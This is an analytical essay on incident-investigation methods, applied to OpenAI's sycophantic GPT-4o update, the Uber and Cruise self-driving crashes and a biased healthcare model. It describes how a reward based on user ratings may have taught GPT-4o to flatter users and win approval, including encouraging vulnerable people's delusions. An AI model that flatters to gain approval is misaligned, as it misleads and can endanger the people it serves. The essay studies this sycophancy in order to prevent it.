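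Causes don't belong in the timeline, because they are inferences. OpenAI knows that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Whether the reward made the model sycophantic is a hypothesis, and the company's confidence in it has varied. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, stated without qualification that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, the company offered an "early assessment" that several changes "may have played a part". By November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries were reporting that OpenAI's teams had identified the cause as the weight they had given to exchanges that users liked. That may reflect later work inside the company, but neither of OpenAI's own accounts describes an experiment that would settle the question.

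Outside OpenAI, MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to another possible cause, a change in the system prompt. OpenAI's first repair was also an edit to the system prompt, but the repair is poor evidence about the cause, because telling a model to stop flattering people can reduce flattery regardless of what started it.

### Asking why, twice

The **five whys** method comes from Toyota. *Just say the word* (Ballé, 2026) retells the standard example from Taiichi Ohno, the architect of Toyota's production system. A machine stopped because an overload blew its fuse. The overload came from a bearing that was poorly lubricated because its oil pump was weak. The pump was weak because its shaft had worn, and the shaft had worn because no strainer kept metal scrap out. A new fuse would have restarted the machine for a while, but a strainer dealt with the source of the wear.

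Here are two chains for GPT-4o, both using OpenAI's second account.

| | Why did the model flatter people? | Why did a flattering model reach the public? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training rewarded agreeable answers too much. | OpenAI launched it although some testers were uneasy. |
| 2 | The update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. | The offline tests and the user trial looked good, and OpenAI gave them more weight. |
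| 3 | One change added a reward based on user ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. | No launch test tracked sycophancy, and the trial mostly recorded whether users liked the model. |
| 4 | The new reward had looked beneficial by itself. | Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not become part of the launch process. |
| 5 | OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them. | OpenAI reviewed general behaviour less formally than recognised safety risks. |
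| "Root cause" | How OpenAI combines training signals | What OpenAI allows to block a launch |

Both chains are legitimate, though the first depends more on OpenAI's guesses. They reach different causes because they start from different questions. Someone who had only the first chain would rebalance the rewards, but the same launch process could then miss a different personality fault. The second chain alone would lead them to add a sycophancy test that could block launches. Training might still produce flattering models, so the test would have to catch every one.

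OpenAI's first account stayed close to the first chain and didn't mention the testers or the decision to launch. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) and compared it to a good report on a service outage. Stopping at the first convenient cause is probably the most common error in root cause analysis. Ballé attributes it partly to habit, since a plausible answer feels like understanding, and partly to pressure from colleagues who want to get back to work.

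The chain of causes in the second account could also be extended. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial were more likely to return to HH daily, and the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. A sixth "why" might therefore be whether commercial goals made the trial results so persuasive. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions return rates. The company's spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI tracks them because they show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

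The second chain also makes it easy to blame whoever approved the launch, because that person acted last. Investigators can ask whether another competent manager, given the same test results and vague unease, would also have approved it. If so, replacing the manager would change very little. OpenAI avoided blaming an individual by writing that "we" decided to launch. That is fair to the people involved, but readers cannot tell who had the authority to delay the launch.

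A reader's comment on Lean Blog's *The 5 Whys Only Work When They're Sequential, Not Scattershot* (2009) suggests a quick way to check the chain by reading it from the bottom up with "therefore" between the steps. "No launch test tracked sycophancy, therefore the tests looked good" doesn't follow. The tests looked good because they didn't track sycophancy *and* because HH did well on what they did measure, but the column has room for only one of these causes.

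### The case against five whys

A broader criticism of five whys, which includes the "therefore" problem, is that it follows a single path when most accidents have several. Suppose a nurse gives a drug to the wrong patient. One team might find that nobody checked the wristband because it was missing, and that it was missing because a badly designed printer had jammed and broken. Another team might start with two patients with similar names in the same room and end at a shortage of nurses during a norovirus outbreak. A fuller causal tree for this error has more than 75 causes and contributing factors on 30 pathways, while a single chain leads to only one target for action.

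The method also favours the deepest cause without good reason. A device that blocks the drug until the nurse scans a wristband would probably prevent more such errors than a better printer, even though the missing scan comes much earlier in the chain of questions. And people cannot answer "why?" with a cause they have never heard of. Teruyuki Minoura, a former Toyota executive, warned that people tend to deduce the answers without going to look.

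A popular training example shows what a chain of why-questions can leave out. In it, cleaning is wearing away the Washington Monument, and the cause is traced through pigeon droppings, spiders and midges to lights that come on too early in the evening. The real case concerned the Lincoln Memorial and did not involve pigeons. Turning the lights on an hour later reduced the midges by about 85%, but tourists who had driven a long way to take photographs complained every day, and the old lighting hours were restored. Asking why there were midges would not have revealed that tourists would object to the change.

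Kitchen Soap's *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (2014), a critique written for software engineers, recommends asking "how" instead of "why". The wording probably matters most in interviews. "Why did you approve the launch?" sounds like an accusation, while "How did you decide?" invites people to describe the information they had at the time.

Defenders reply that the critics are attacking bad practice. Lean Blog (2015) agrees that complex problems often have no single root cause, and recommends letting the questions branch and recording the branches on a diagram. Ballé argues that the method was never meant for novices, who produce answers such as "human error", whereas an expert asks what condition was abnormal this time. A car may fail to start on a freezing morning because of the cold, a worn battery and thickened oil, though perhaps none of the three would have been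 enough alone.

This defence is reasonable, but it gives up the simplicity that made five whys popular. The method is also harder to apply to AI. Ohno could base each answer on his knowledge of how a lubrication pump works, but nobody understands nearly as well how a new reward changes a large language model's behaviour. A chain of whys about training can therefore go well beyond the evidence without anyone noticing. The questions are still a good way to list possible causes, as long as nobody treats the fifth answer as an established one.

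### Sorting the suspects on a fishbone diagram

A **fishbone diagram** lets investigators follow several lines of inquiry at once. The Japanese engineer Kaoru Ishikawa popularised it in the 1960s. The problem goes at the fish's head, categories of cause form the large bones, and specific causes branch off them. Factories often use manpower, machines, materials, methods and measurement as the categories. For an AI agent, Ezell and colleagues' categories of system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors would also work.

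For GPT-4o, a "training" bone would hold the reward based on user ratings, the changes to memory and the fresher data. "Measurement" would hold the lack of a sycophancy test and a trial that recorded approval. "Decisions" would hold the testers' vague warning and the lack of any rule that let such a warning stop a launch, and "goals" would hold the interest in return rates. A "use" bone is also worth adding, because flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to stop taking medication than to someone polishing a cover letter, and OpenAI admitted that it had not focused on how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

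The empty categories prompt people to look where they otherwise wouldn't. But a fishbone gives a guess the same space as a documented fact. For example, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The diagram also can't show which causes had to occur together.

### Drawing a fault tree

A fault tree does show this. The investigator writes one unwanted event at the top, asks what would be enough to produce it, and joins the answers with gates. Under an **AND gate**, the event above happens only if all the events below happen. Under an **OR gate**, any one of them is enough. The investigator continues downwards until the remaining events need no further explanation or nothing more is known about them.

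A small tree for the GPT-4o release might look like this:

- A flattering update reaches all users (AND)
  - Training produces a flattering model
  - The offline tests miss the flattery
  - The user trial misses the flattery
  - Expert testing fails to stop the launch (OR)
    - The testers notice nothing wrong
    - The testers object, but managers launch anyway

If the events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate's probability is one minus the product of the chances that each event does not happen. All the numbers that follow are made up.

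Suppose testers miss a flattering model 5% of the time, and managers overrule them 5% of the time when they do notice one. Expert testing then fails with probability 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975, or about 0.1. Suppose also that the offline tests miss 20% of flattering models and the user trial misses 30%. All three checks fail with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006, or 0.6%. If one candidate model in 20 is flattering, a bad release should happen about once in 3,300 updates.

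But the checks, like the slices in the Swiss cheese model, may not be independent. Suppose that 10% of the time the three checks share a blind spot and all miss the fault, and that otherwise they behave as before. The probability that all three miss it becomes 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.006) = 0.1054, or about 10.5%. A bad release now happens about once in 190 updates, although each check still looks fairly good on its own. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the blind spot, so making the individual checks more accurate would hardly help.

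OpenAI's checks were probably less independent than this. Its user trials recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of rating. If the reward taught the model to win approval by flattery, the flattery would also have improved its trial results, so the fault may have made the model more likely to pass. The expert testers, who judged the model in a different way, were the ones who noticed something. Another check based on user approval would have added very little.

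Engineers also use fault trees to find **minimal cut sets**. A cut set is a combination of events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one event would make it insufficient. The tree above has two minimal cut sets:

1. Training produces a flattering model, the offline tests miss it, the user trial misses it, and the testers notice nothing.
2. Training produces a flattering model, the offline tests miss it, the user trial misses it, and managers overrule the testers.

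The second set is close to what happened in April. Giving testers a veto would remove that set but leave the first. An offline test that reliably caught sycophancy would block both, as long as a bad result stopped the launch. If a shared blind spot can defeat all three checks, then a flattering model and that blind spot form a much shorter minimal cut set. Short sets deserve attention first because fewer things have to go wrong for the harm to occur.

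For AI, the structure of a fault tree is more reliable than the probabilities assigned to it. A valve maker can count failures over millions of hours of use, but OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT, so any failure rate for its launch checks would be close to a guess. A fault tree also treats each event as either happening or not, whereas a model can be more or less sycophantic, so two analysts who set different thresholds for sycophancy will get different probabilities from the same tests.

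### Testing every link

A fault tree shows how an event could happen. **Why-because analysis**, which investigators have used on aviation, rail and shipping accidents, is a stricter method for establishing what did happen. The investigator draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then applies the counterfactual test to every arrow. The investigator also applies a sufficiency test, checking whether all the listed causes together would guarantee the effect. If they would not, something is missing from the graph.

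The link from the good user trial to the launch seems to pass the first test, since OpenAI said it decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. If the trial had gone badly and testers had been uneasy, it would presumably have waited.

The missing sycophancy test is harder to judge. OpenAI ran some tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop launches. If it had treated a sycophancy test the same way, HH might have scored badly and been released anyway. The factor that passes the counterfactual test is therefore the lack of a sycophancy test with the power to block a launch. A counterfactual needs this much detail about what would have been there instead, because otherwise almost any missing safeguard can seem decisive.

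The weakest link runs from the new reward to the sycophancy. Altman wrote after the incident that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included GG, the March version that OpenAI had just restored. GG came out before the update that added the new reward, so the reward can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy, though it may still explain why HH was so much worse.

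GG's record also shows how much an inquiry's findings depend on the event at the top of the graph. If that event is "the April update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic", restoring GG fixed the problem within days, but if it is "ChatGPT encourages vulnerable people's delusions", the problem continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, so an inquiry into HH alone would probably miss most of what went wrong in those conversations.

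The sufficiency test is also inconclusive for the training changes. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the new reward, the memory changes and the fresher data would together make a model sycophantic every time, or whether any two of them would be enough. OpenAI would have to retrain models with different combinations to find out.

### Judging the decision without the outcome

Overruling the testers easily passes the counterfactual test, because HH would not have gone out on 25 April if OpenAI had listened to them. That does not show that OpenAI should have known there was a problem, because the testers' hint looks more important in hindsight. OpenAI came close to saying it should have known when it wrote that "looking back" the testers had been hinting at something important.

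In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in three experiments. A medical journal later reprinted the paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read something false.

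Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. In all 24 such comparisons, which covered several events, naming an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Naming an outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among students who thought the Gurkas had won.

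In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students tried to guess the answers of other students who did not know the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. So the students did not fully set aside what they knew, whether answering for themselves or for others. Fischhoff noted, however, that some adjustment can be rational, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was.

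Later evidence on these experiments is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replication studies, lists one successful replication with 890 participants and two failures. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome lowered their average estimate from about 59% to 49% when asked to judge as if they did not know it. A clear instruction may therefore help more than Fischhoff found, but an investigation that relied on it alone would be taking a risk.

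**Outcome bias** is a separate error, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 participants and found a larger effect. Even participants who thought outcomes should not count showed the bias.

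To judge OpenAI's launch fairly, an investigator would need to know how often testers had called a model "slightly off" when nothing was wrong. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that they said this about 6 of 20 candidate models and only one of the six was harmful. Holding back all six would have stopped one bad launch and delayed five good ones. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, that might well be worthwhile, but the five false alarms would make the decision to launch look less foolish than it does when HH is the only example.

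The missing test is harder to excuse, and criticizing it depends less on hindsight. OpenAI's own published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, so the company could be expected to test whether its models followed them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that a researcher had warned of sycophantic models in 2021 and that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Investigators can also test how strong a warning was. They could take the evidence OpenAI had before each of several launches, remove anything that identifies the version, and ask reviewers which launches they would have delayed. If the reviewers chose to delay HH no more often than updates that caused no trouble, the warning was weaker than it now seems.

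## Extending the analysis to the organisation: two self-driving car crashes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so her inattention passes the counterfactual test, and many causal chains would stop there.

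The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) goes much further than this, but its statement of probable cause includes only the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. The report lists Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lack of oversight.

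Causal chains tend to end at the operator or the machine partly because the best evidence is there. A camera recorded when the operator looked down and for how long. Uber's lack of a safety department lasted throughout the testing programme, so it doesn't fit naturally into a sequence of events. It is also harder to say what a safety department would have done differently.

### How CAST and AcciMap work

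CAST, the accident-investigation method based on Nancy Leveson's work, starts from a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, divide the method into five steps:

1. State the loss, the hazard that led to it and the safety rule that should have prevented the hazard, then list the events.
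2. Draw the control structure, showing the instructions each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
3. Ask of each controller what it was responsible for, what it did, what it believed and why that made sense at the time.
4. Look for flaws in the structure as a whole, especially in coordination and feedback.
5. Derive recommendations.

The third step protects against hindsight bias because investigators have to work out how things looked at the time, although explaining a decision doesn't excuse it.

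AcciMap, which the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen introduced in 1997, sorts causes by level. The investigator writes each decision, action or condition in a box, places it at one of six levels and draws arrows to whatever it influenced. For the Tempe crash, the levels might include these entries:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Government | Arizona allowed testing without reviewing safety plans |
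| Regulators and associations | Federal safety reports were voluntary |
| Company management and local planning | Uber had no safety division |
| Technical and operational management | Uber put one operator in each car instead of two |
| Driving | The operator was looking at her phone |
| Equipment and environment | The software kept losing track of the pedestrian's movement |

The empty rows of an AcciMap, like the bones of a fishbone diagram, prompt investigators to look beyond the driver. CAST usually takes longer because investigators examine each controller's reasons and feedback in more detail.

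### The Uber crash as a failure of control

The NTSB collected enough evidence for a fairly full CAST analysis, although it did not use CAST itself. The loss was Herzberg's death. The hazard was a test car on a collision course with a person, and the safety rule required either the software or the operator to slow or steer the car in time.

| Controller | What it controlled | Feedback it received |
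|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steering, speed and braking | Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light |
| Operator | Could take over at any moment | View of the road, a tablet and some audible alerts |
| Uber's managers | Software design, staffing and rules for operators | Crash records, staff reports and video that they rarely watched |
| Arizona | Permission to test on its roads | Almost none |
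| NHTSA, the federal road safety agency | Vehicle standards and guidance | Voluntary reports from developers |

#### The driving software

The car's sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
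| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The changing labels were so harmful because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no known movement. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict motion, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk.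 It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone consistently as a pedestrian.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

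Removing the one-second delay alone would have helped less than one might expect, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had started braking then, within the limit, the time to impact t would satisfy 19.3t − 5t³/6 = 22, ignoring the gentle slowing already under way. This gives a t of about 1.2 seconds and an impact speed of about 35 mph, or nearer to 30 mph allowing for the slowing. Under the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the same rough calculation gives 20 to 25 mph. An investigator who tested only the delay would miss most of this difference.

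#### The operator

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. Investigators using CAST need to ask people what they believed and check the answers.

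Uber banned phone use, and she had no good reason to be watching television. But somebody in her position could easily come to think that looking away was safe. She had completed this route 73 times with the software in control, and earlier that evening she had looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without consequence. People monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails, which psychologists call **automation complacency**, so improving a system can make its supervision worse.

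#### Uber's managers

Managers had evidence that phone use was a wider problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the rule against it, and retrained nine and dismissed nine. Spot checks of the video were infrequent and usually followed a report about a particular operator, so there were probably more violations. Uber treated each case as individual misconduct, but after 18 it should have suspected that the job itself made the rule hard to keep.

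In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had been recording unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made this simpler, so Uber gave the task to the driver, which let the company run more cars. Although it wasn't in the job description, the second operator had also helped watch the road, and their presence would have discouraged the driver from watching television.

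Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies had technical reasons for this, as the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research organisation, Thatcham Research, staged the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed substantially.

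Nobody was responsible for assessing the combined effect of these decisions. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations covered the role without experience in safety management. The crash record may also have been falsely reassuring. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

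#### Arizona and the federal government

Uber moved its testing to Arizona after California insisted on permits. Arizona's governor encouraged the move, probably hoping for economic growth. Arizona did not require developers to apply before testing. An order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement about cars with nobody inside, but Uber's cars had operators, so the company did not have to file one.

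NHTSA invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require or evaluate them. By the time the NTSB finished its report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had testing permits in California alone. The federal government traditionally regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. In a test car, it is unclear whether the vehicle or the person is driving, so each level of government could assume that the other was responsible.

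#### Flaws between the controllers

Most of these decisions seem defensible individually because each relied on another safeguard working. Engineers could suppress braking because an operator was supposed to be watching, and managers could remove the second operator because the remaining one had a tablet that was easier to use. Volvo's braking system could be off because Uber's software was controlling the car, but that software was less capable in some emergencies than the system it replaced.

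Uber also shared knowledge poorly within the organisation. It used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators met such people routinely, but the designers left this behaviour out of the software's path predictions. Managers could have used the inward-facing camera to see that operators weren't watching the road, but only if someone reviewed the video.

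To address these gaps, the NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal safety management system, that NHTSA make safety assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review applications before testing. By then, Uber had restored the second operator, installed cameras that alert inattentive drivers immediately and stopped suppressing emergency braking. It had also changed its radar frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority, which let it keep Volvo's braking on. These last changes resolved a real technical conflict, but Uber could have made them before the crash.

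### Eight methods, one crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (2019), Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight accident analysis methods to the Tempe crash to find one suitable for a proposed British road investigation body. The methods included fault trees, CAST, AcciMap and **HFACS**, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed HFACS for aviation, basing it on the Swiss cheese model. It gives investigators a fixed list of categories at four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision and the organisation.

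The methods agreed on the immediate events and differed mainly in how far they looked beyond them:

| Method | What it brought out |
|---|---|
| Fault tree | Three things that had to coincide: the pedestrian's crossing, the lack of emergency braking and the driver's late reaction |
| Timeline of each participant's actions (STEP) | The order of events, but no management or regulatory causes |
| Bow-tie diagram, which puts threats on one side of a hazard and consequences on the other | Six threats and the failed defence against each |
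| HFACS | Overloaded driver, unidentified risks in the testing programme, a routine violation by the driver |
| FRAM, which maps how normal variations combine | 7 of 13 functions not performed as expected |
| EAST-BL, which maps tasks, information and social links | Breakdowns in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 participants |
| CAST | Failures at every level, mostly in control rather than feedback |
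| AcciMap | 39 decisions, actions and events involving 19 participants |

HFACS and the fault tree could both include the phone and the disabled braking, but only CAST and AcciMap covered the role of government. Stanton and colleagues rated AcciMap best overall and used it to derive 21 recommendations, from setting international testing standards to putting phones in the glovebox.

The comparison somewhat favoured AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that two of the four sets of criteria came from the accident theory of Rasmussen, who also developed AcciMap, and they scored the practical criteria using their own judgement. A method that covers more levels will also find more causes, but that doesn't show that the extra causes are correct.

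The comparison also relied on the NTSB's short preliminary report and news coverage, because the full investigation was unfinished. Several of the analyses therefore describe an unlit road, and one of the 21 recommendations is to improve the lighting. The NTSB later found that five of the six nearby street lights were working when police arrived and that they lit Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her. The analyses also blame the failure to brake on the disabled Volvo system and omit two problems in Uber's own software, the one-second delay and the loss of tracking history. Agreement between several methods does not support a conclusion if they all based it on the same mistaken fact.

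CAST's finding that the failures were mostly about control would probably change too, because the full investigation found serious gaps in feedback, including the unwatched video and the late alert. For this crash, better evidence seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of method.

### The Cruise crash and its aftermath

The second crash shows why an investigation should continue past the first impact. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

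Cruise commissioned two investigations, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent, the taxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact and so began to pull over, which is often sensible after a minor bump because it clears the road. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

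Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, used both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He criticises the assumption that a standard manoeuvre will bring a car to a low-risk state whatever has just happened. In CAST terms, the pullover is an unsafe control action with its own causes, which the human driver's role in starting the accident does not explain. This separate hazard also needs its own rule that, after a collision, the car must not move until a person or system has established that nobody is underneath it. An investigator whose diagram ended at the first impact would leave out the pullover and probably conclude that the taxi had been unlucky.

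Cruise then gave regulators an incomplete account. In meetings the next day, its staff played a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging, which more than 100 employees already knew about. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff had relied on the video to show the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably stopped some officials from seeing all of it. The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators.

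Cruise paid for that investigation, and the finding about intent now looks generous. In November 2024, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Regulators are controllers too, and they can restrict a dangerous car only if they know what it did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Until then, Cruise's other taxis were on the road with software that could have made the same mistake. No second dragging is known to have happened in that time, but the public was exposed to the hazard for longer. Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024. Koopman argues that the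 reluctance to admit what had happened damaged the organisation much more than the crash alone would have.

In a CAST analysis of the aftermath, investigators would ask who was responsible for telling regulators, what they thought the officials had already seen, and why none of the people who knew about the dragging made sure it was mentioned. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had concentrated on correcting press reports that blamed their taxi for the first impact. They were defending the company on the part of the accident where it had the better case, which helps to explain the omission.

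### Applying CAST to software that cannot hit anyone

Walsh and Schulker, of the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether this kind of analysis carries over from cars to other AI systems, most of which have no brakes, seats or video cameras. They first reviewed 100 cases of actual harm or near misses from the AI Incident Database and sorted them into 7 kinds of loss and 14 kinds of hazard. Deaths, injuries and property damage were the most common losses, mainly caused by moving machines that failed to keep a safe distance. Systems that support decisions in courts, workplaces and public services more often led to people losing their freedom, income or benefits. None of these losses or hazards is unique to AI, although the way an AI system leads to them may be.

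They then applied CAST to one case, the healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. The loss was death or injury, and the hazard was that patients with serious needs did not get into an extra-care programme. The control structure had four controllers: the model, the engineers who trained it, the administrators who approved it and the doctors who used it.

The model automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile of risk and referred those between the 55th and 97th to doctors for review. Of 10,000 patients, it would therefore enrol about 300, refer 4,200 and do neither for the remaining 5,500. If the model underestimated a patient's needs so badly that they fell into this last group, the doctors' review could not correct the mistake.

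Walsh and Schulker found that engineers, administrators and doctors all lacked feedback on how the model performed in use. They suggest tracking the number of chronic conditions among enrolled patients, which would show whether some groups had to be sicker than others to be enrolled. Their other recommendations include predicting health instead of cost and involving medical experts in the design. They also considered letting doctors decide, with the model only advising them, but noted that this would fail if the doctors shared the model's bias.

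The analysis needed a description of the model's task, its thresholds and a study comparing the patients it had enrolled. All of these were public, partly because outside researchers had examined the model in unusual detail. There is much less evidence about why people made the decisions they did. Walsh and Schulker attribute the doctors' behaviour to trust in the model and a similar bias, and the engineers' choice to limited awareness of the medical and social context. These explanations are plausible, but Walsh and Schulker cite no interviews, emails or design documents to support them.

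Public data will often be insufficient for CAST's third step. Outsiders can usually reconstruct what a system did and who was formally in charge of it, but establishing what people believed requires access to them and their records. Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data, and investigators interviewed the operator, her colleagues and her supervisor. An analyst working from press reports about a chatbot should mark what people believed as unknown instead of filling it in with a plausible guess.

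### Would another analyst find the same causes?

If two competent teams would find different causes from the same evidence, the recommendations depend partly on which team did the work. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance. Suppose two analysts each sort 100 factors into "individual" and "organisational", each calls 80 of them individual, and they agree on 80 of the 100. They would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

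HFACS has the most evidence because its fixed categories make agreement easy to measure. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) trained 125 safety professionals for two days and asked them to sort 95 causes from real accidents into its 19 categories. The researchers judged the agreement acceptable. When participants repeated the task two weeks later, they agreed slightly more with their own earlier answers than they had with one another's. The research team included both of the method's inventors. Olsen and Shorrock (2010), who had no such stake, tested a version adapted by the Australian military and found agreement too low to rely on.

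Even the favourable result covers only part of an investigation, because the participants sorted causes that somebody else had already identified and separated. In a real inquiry, analysts first have to decide what counts as a cause, and they can disagree about that.

The evidence on AcciMap and CAST is weaker. Stanton and colleagues found little information on the reliability or validity of most of the eight methods, and called for studies of AcciMap in particular. AcciMap has no fixed categories, so it can be used in any industry but leaves more to the analyst's judgement. Stanton and colleagues recommend adding a standard list of participants and factors, as researchers have done for lorry crashes. This would probably improve agreement between analysts, but they may then overlook causes that aren't on the list, which could be the more interesting ones in AI incidents.

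An easy precaution is to have two people draw the control structure separately, then compare the results. Where their drawings differ, the responsibility is often unclear in the organisation itself. Two analysts might well have disagreed about who was in charge of safety at Uber.

### Slow, and nobody to blame?

Critics complain that systems methods take too long, and Stanton and colleagues list the time and knowledge needed to draw a control structure among CAST's weaknesses. The Tempe investigation lasted 20 months. A company that changes its model every few weeks can't wait that long, but it can act before the analysis is finished. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and the NTSB told the company about safety problems while still investigating. Not every incident needs a full analysis, either. Stanton and colleagues accept that nobody could produce an AcciMap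 for each of Britain's roughly 1,700 annual road deaths, and would reserve the method for the worst crashes and for types of crash that keep recurring.

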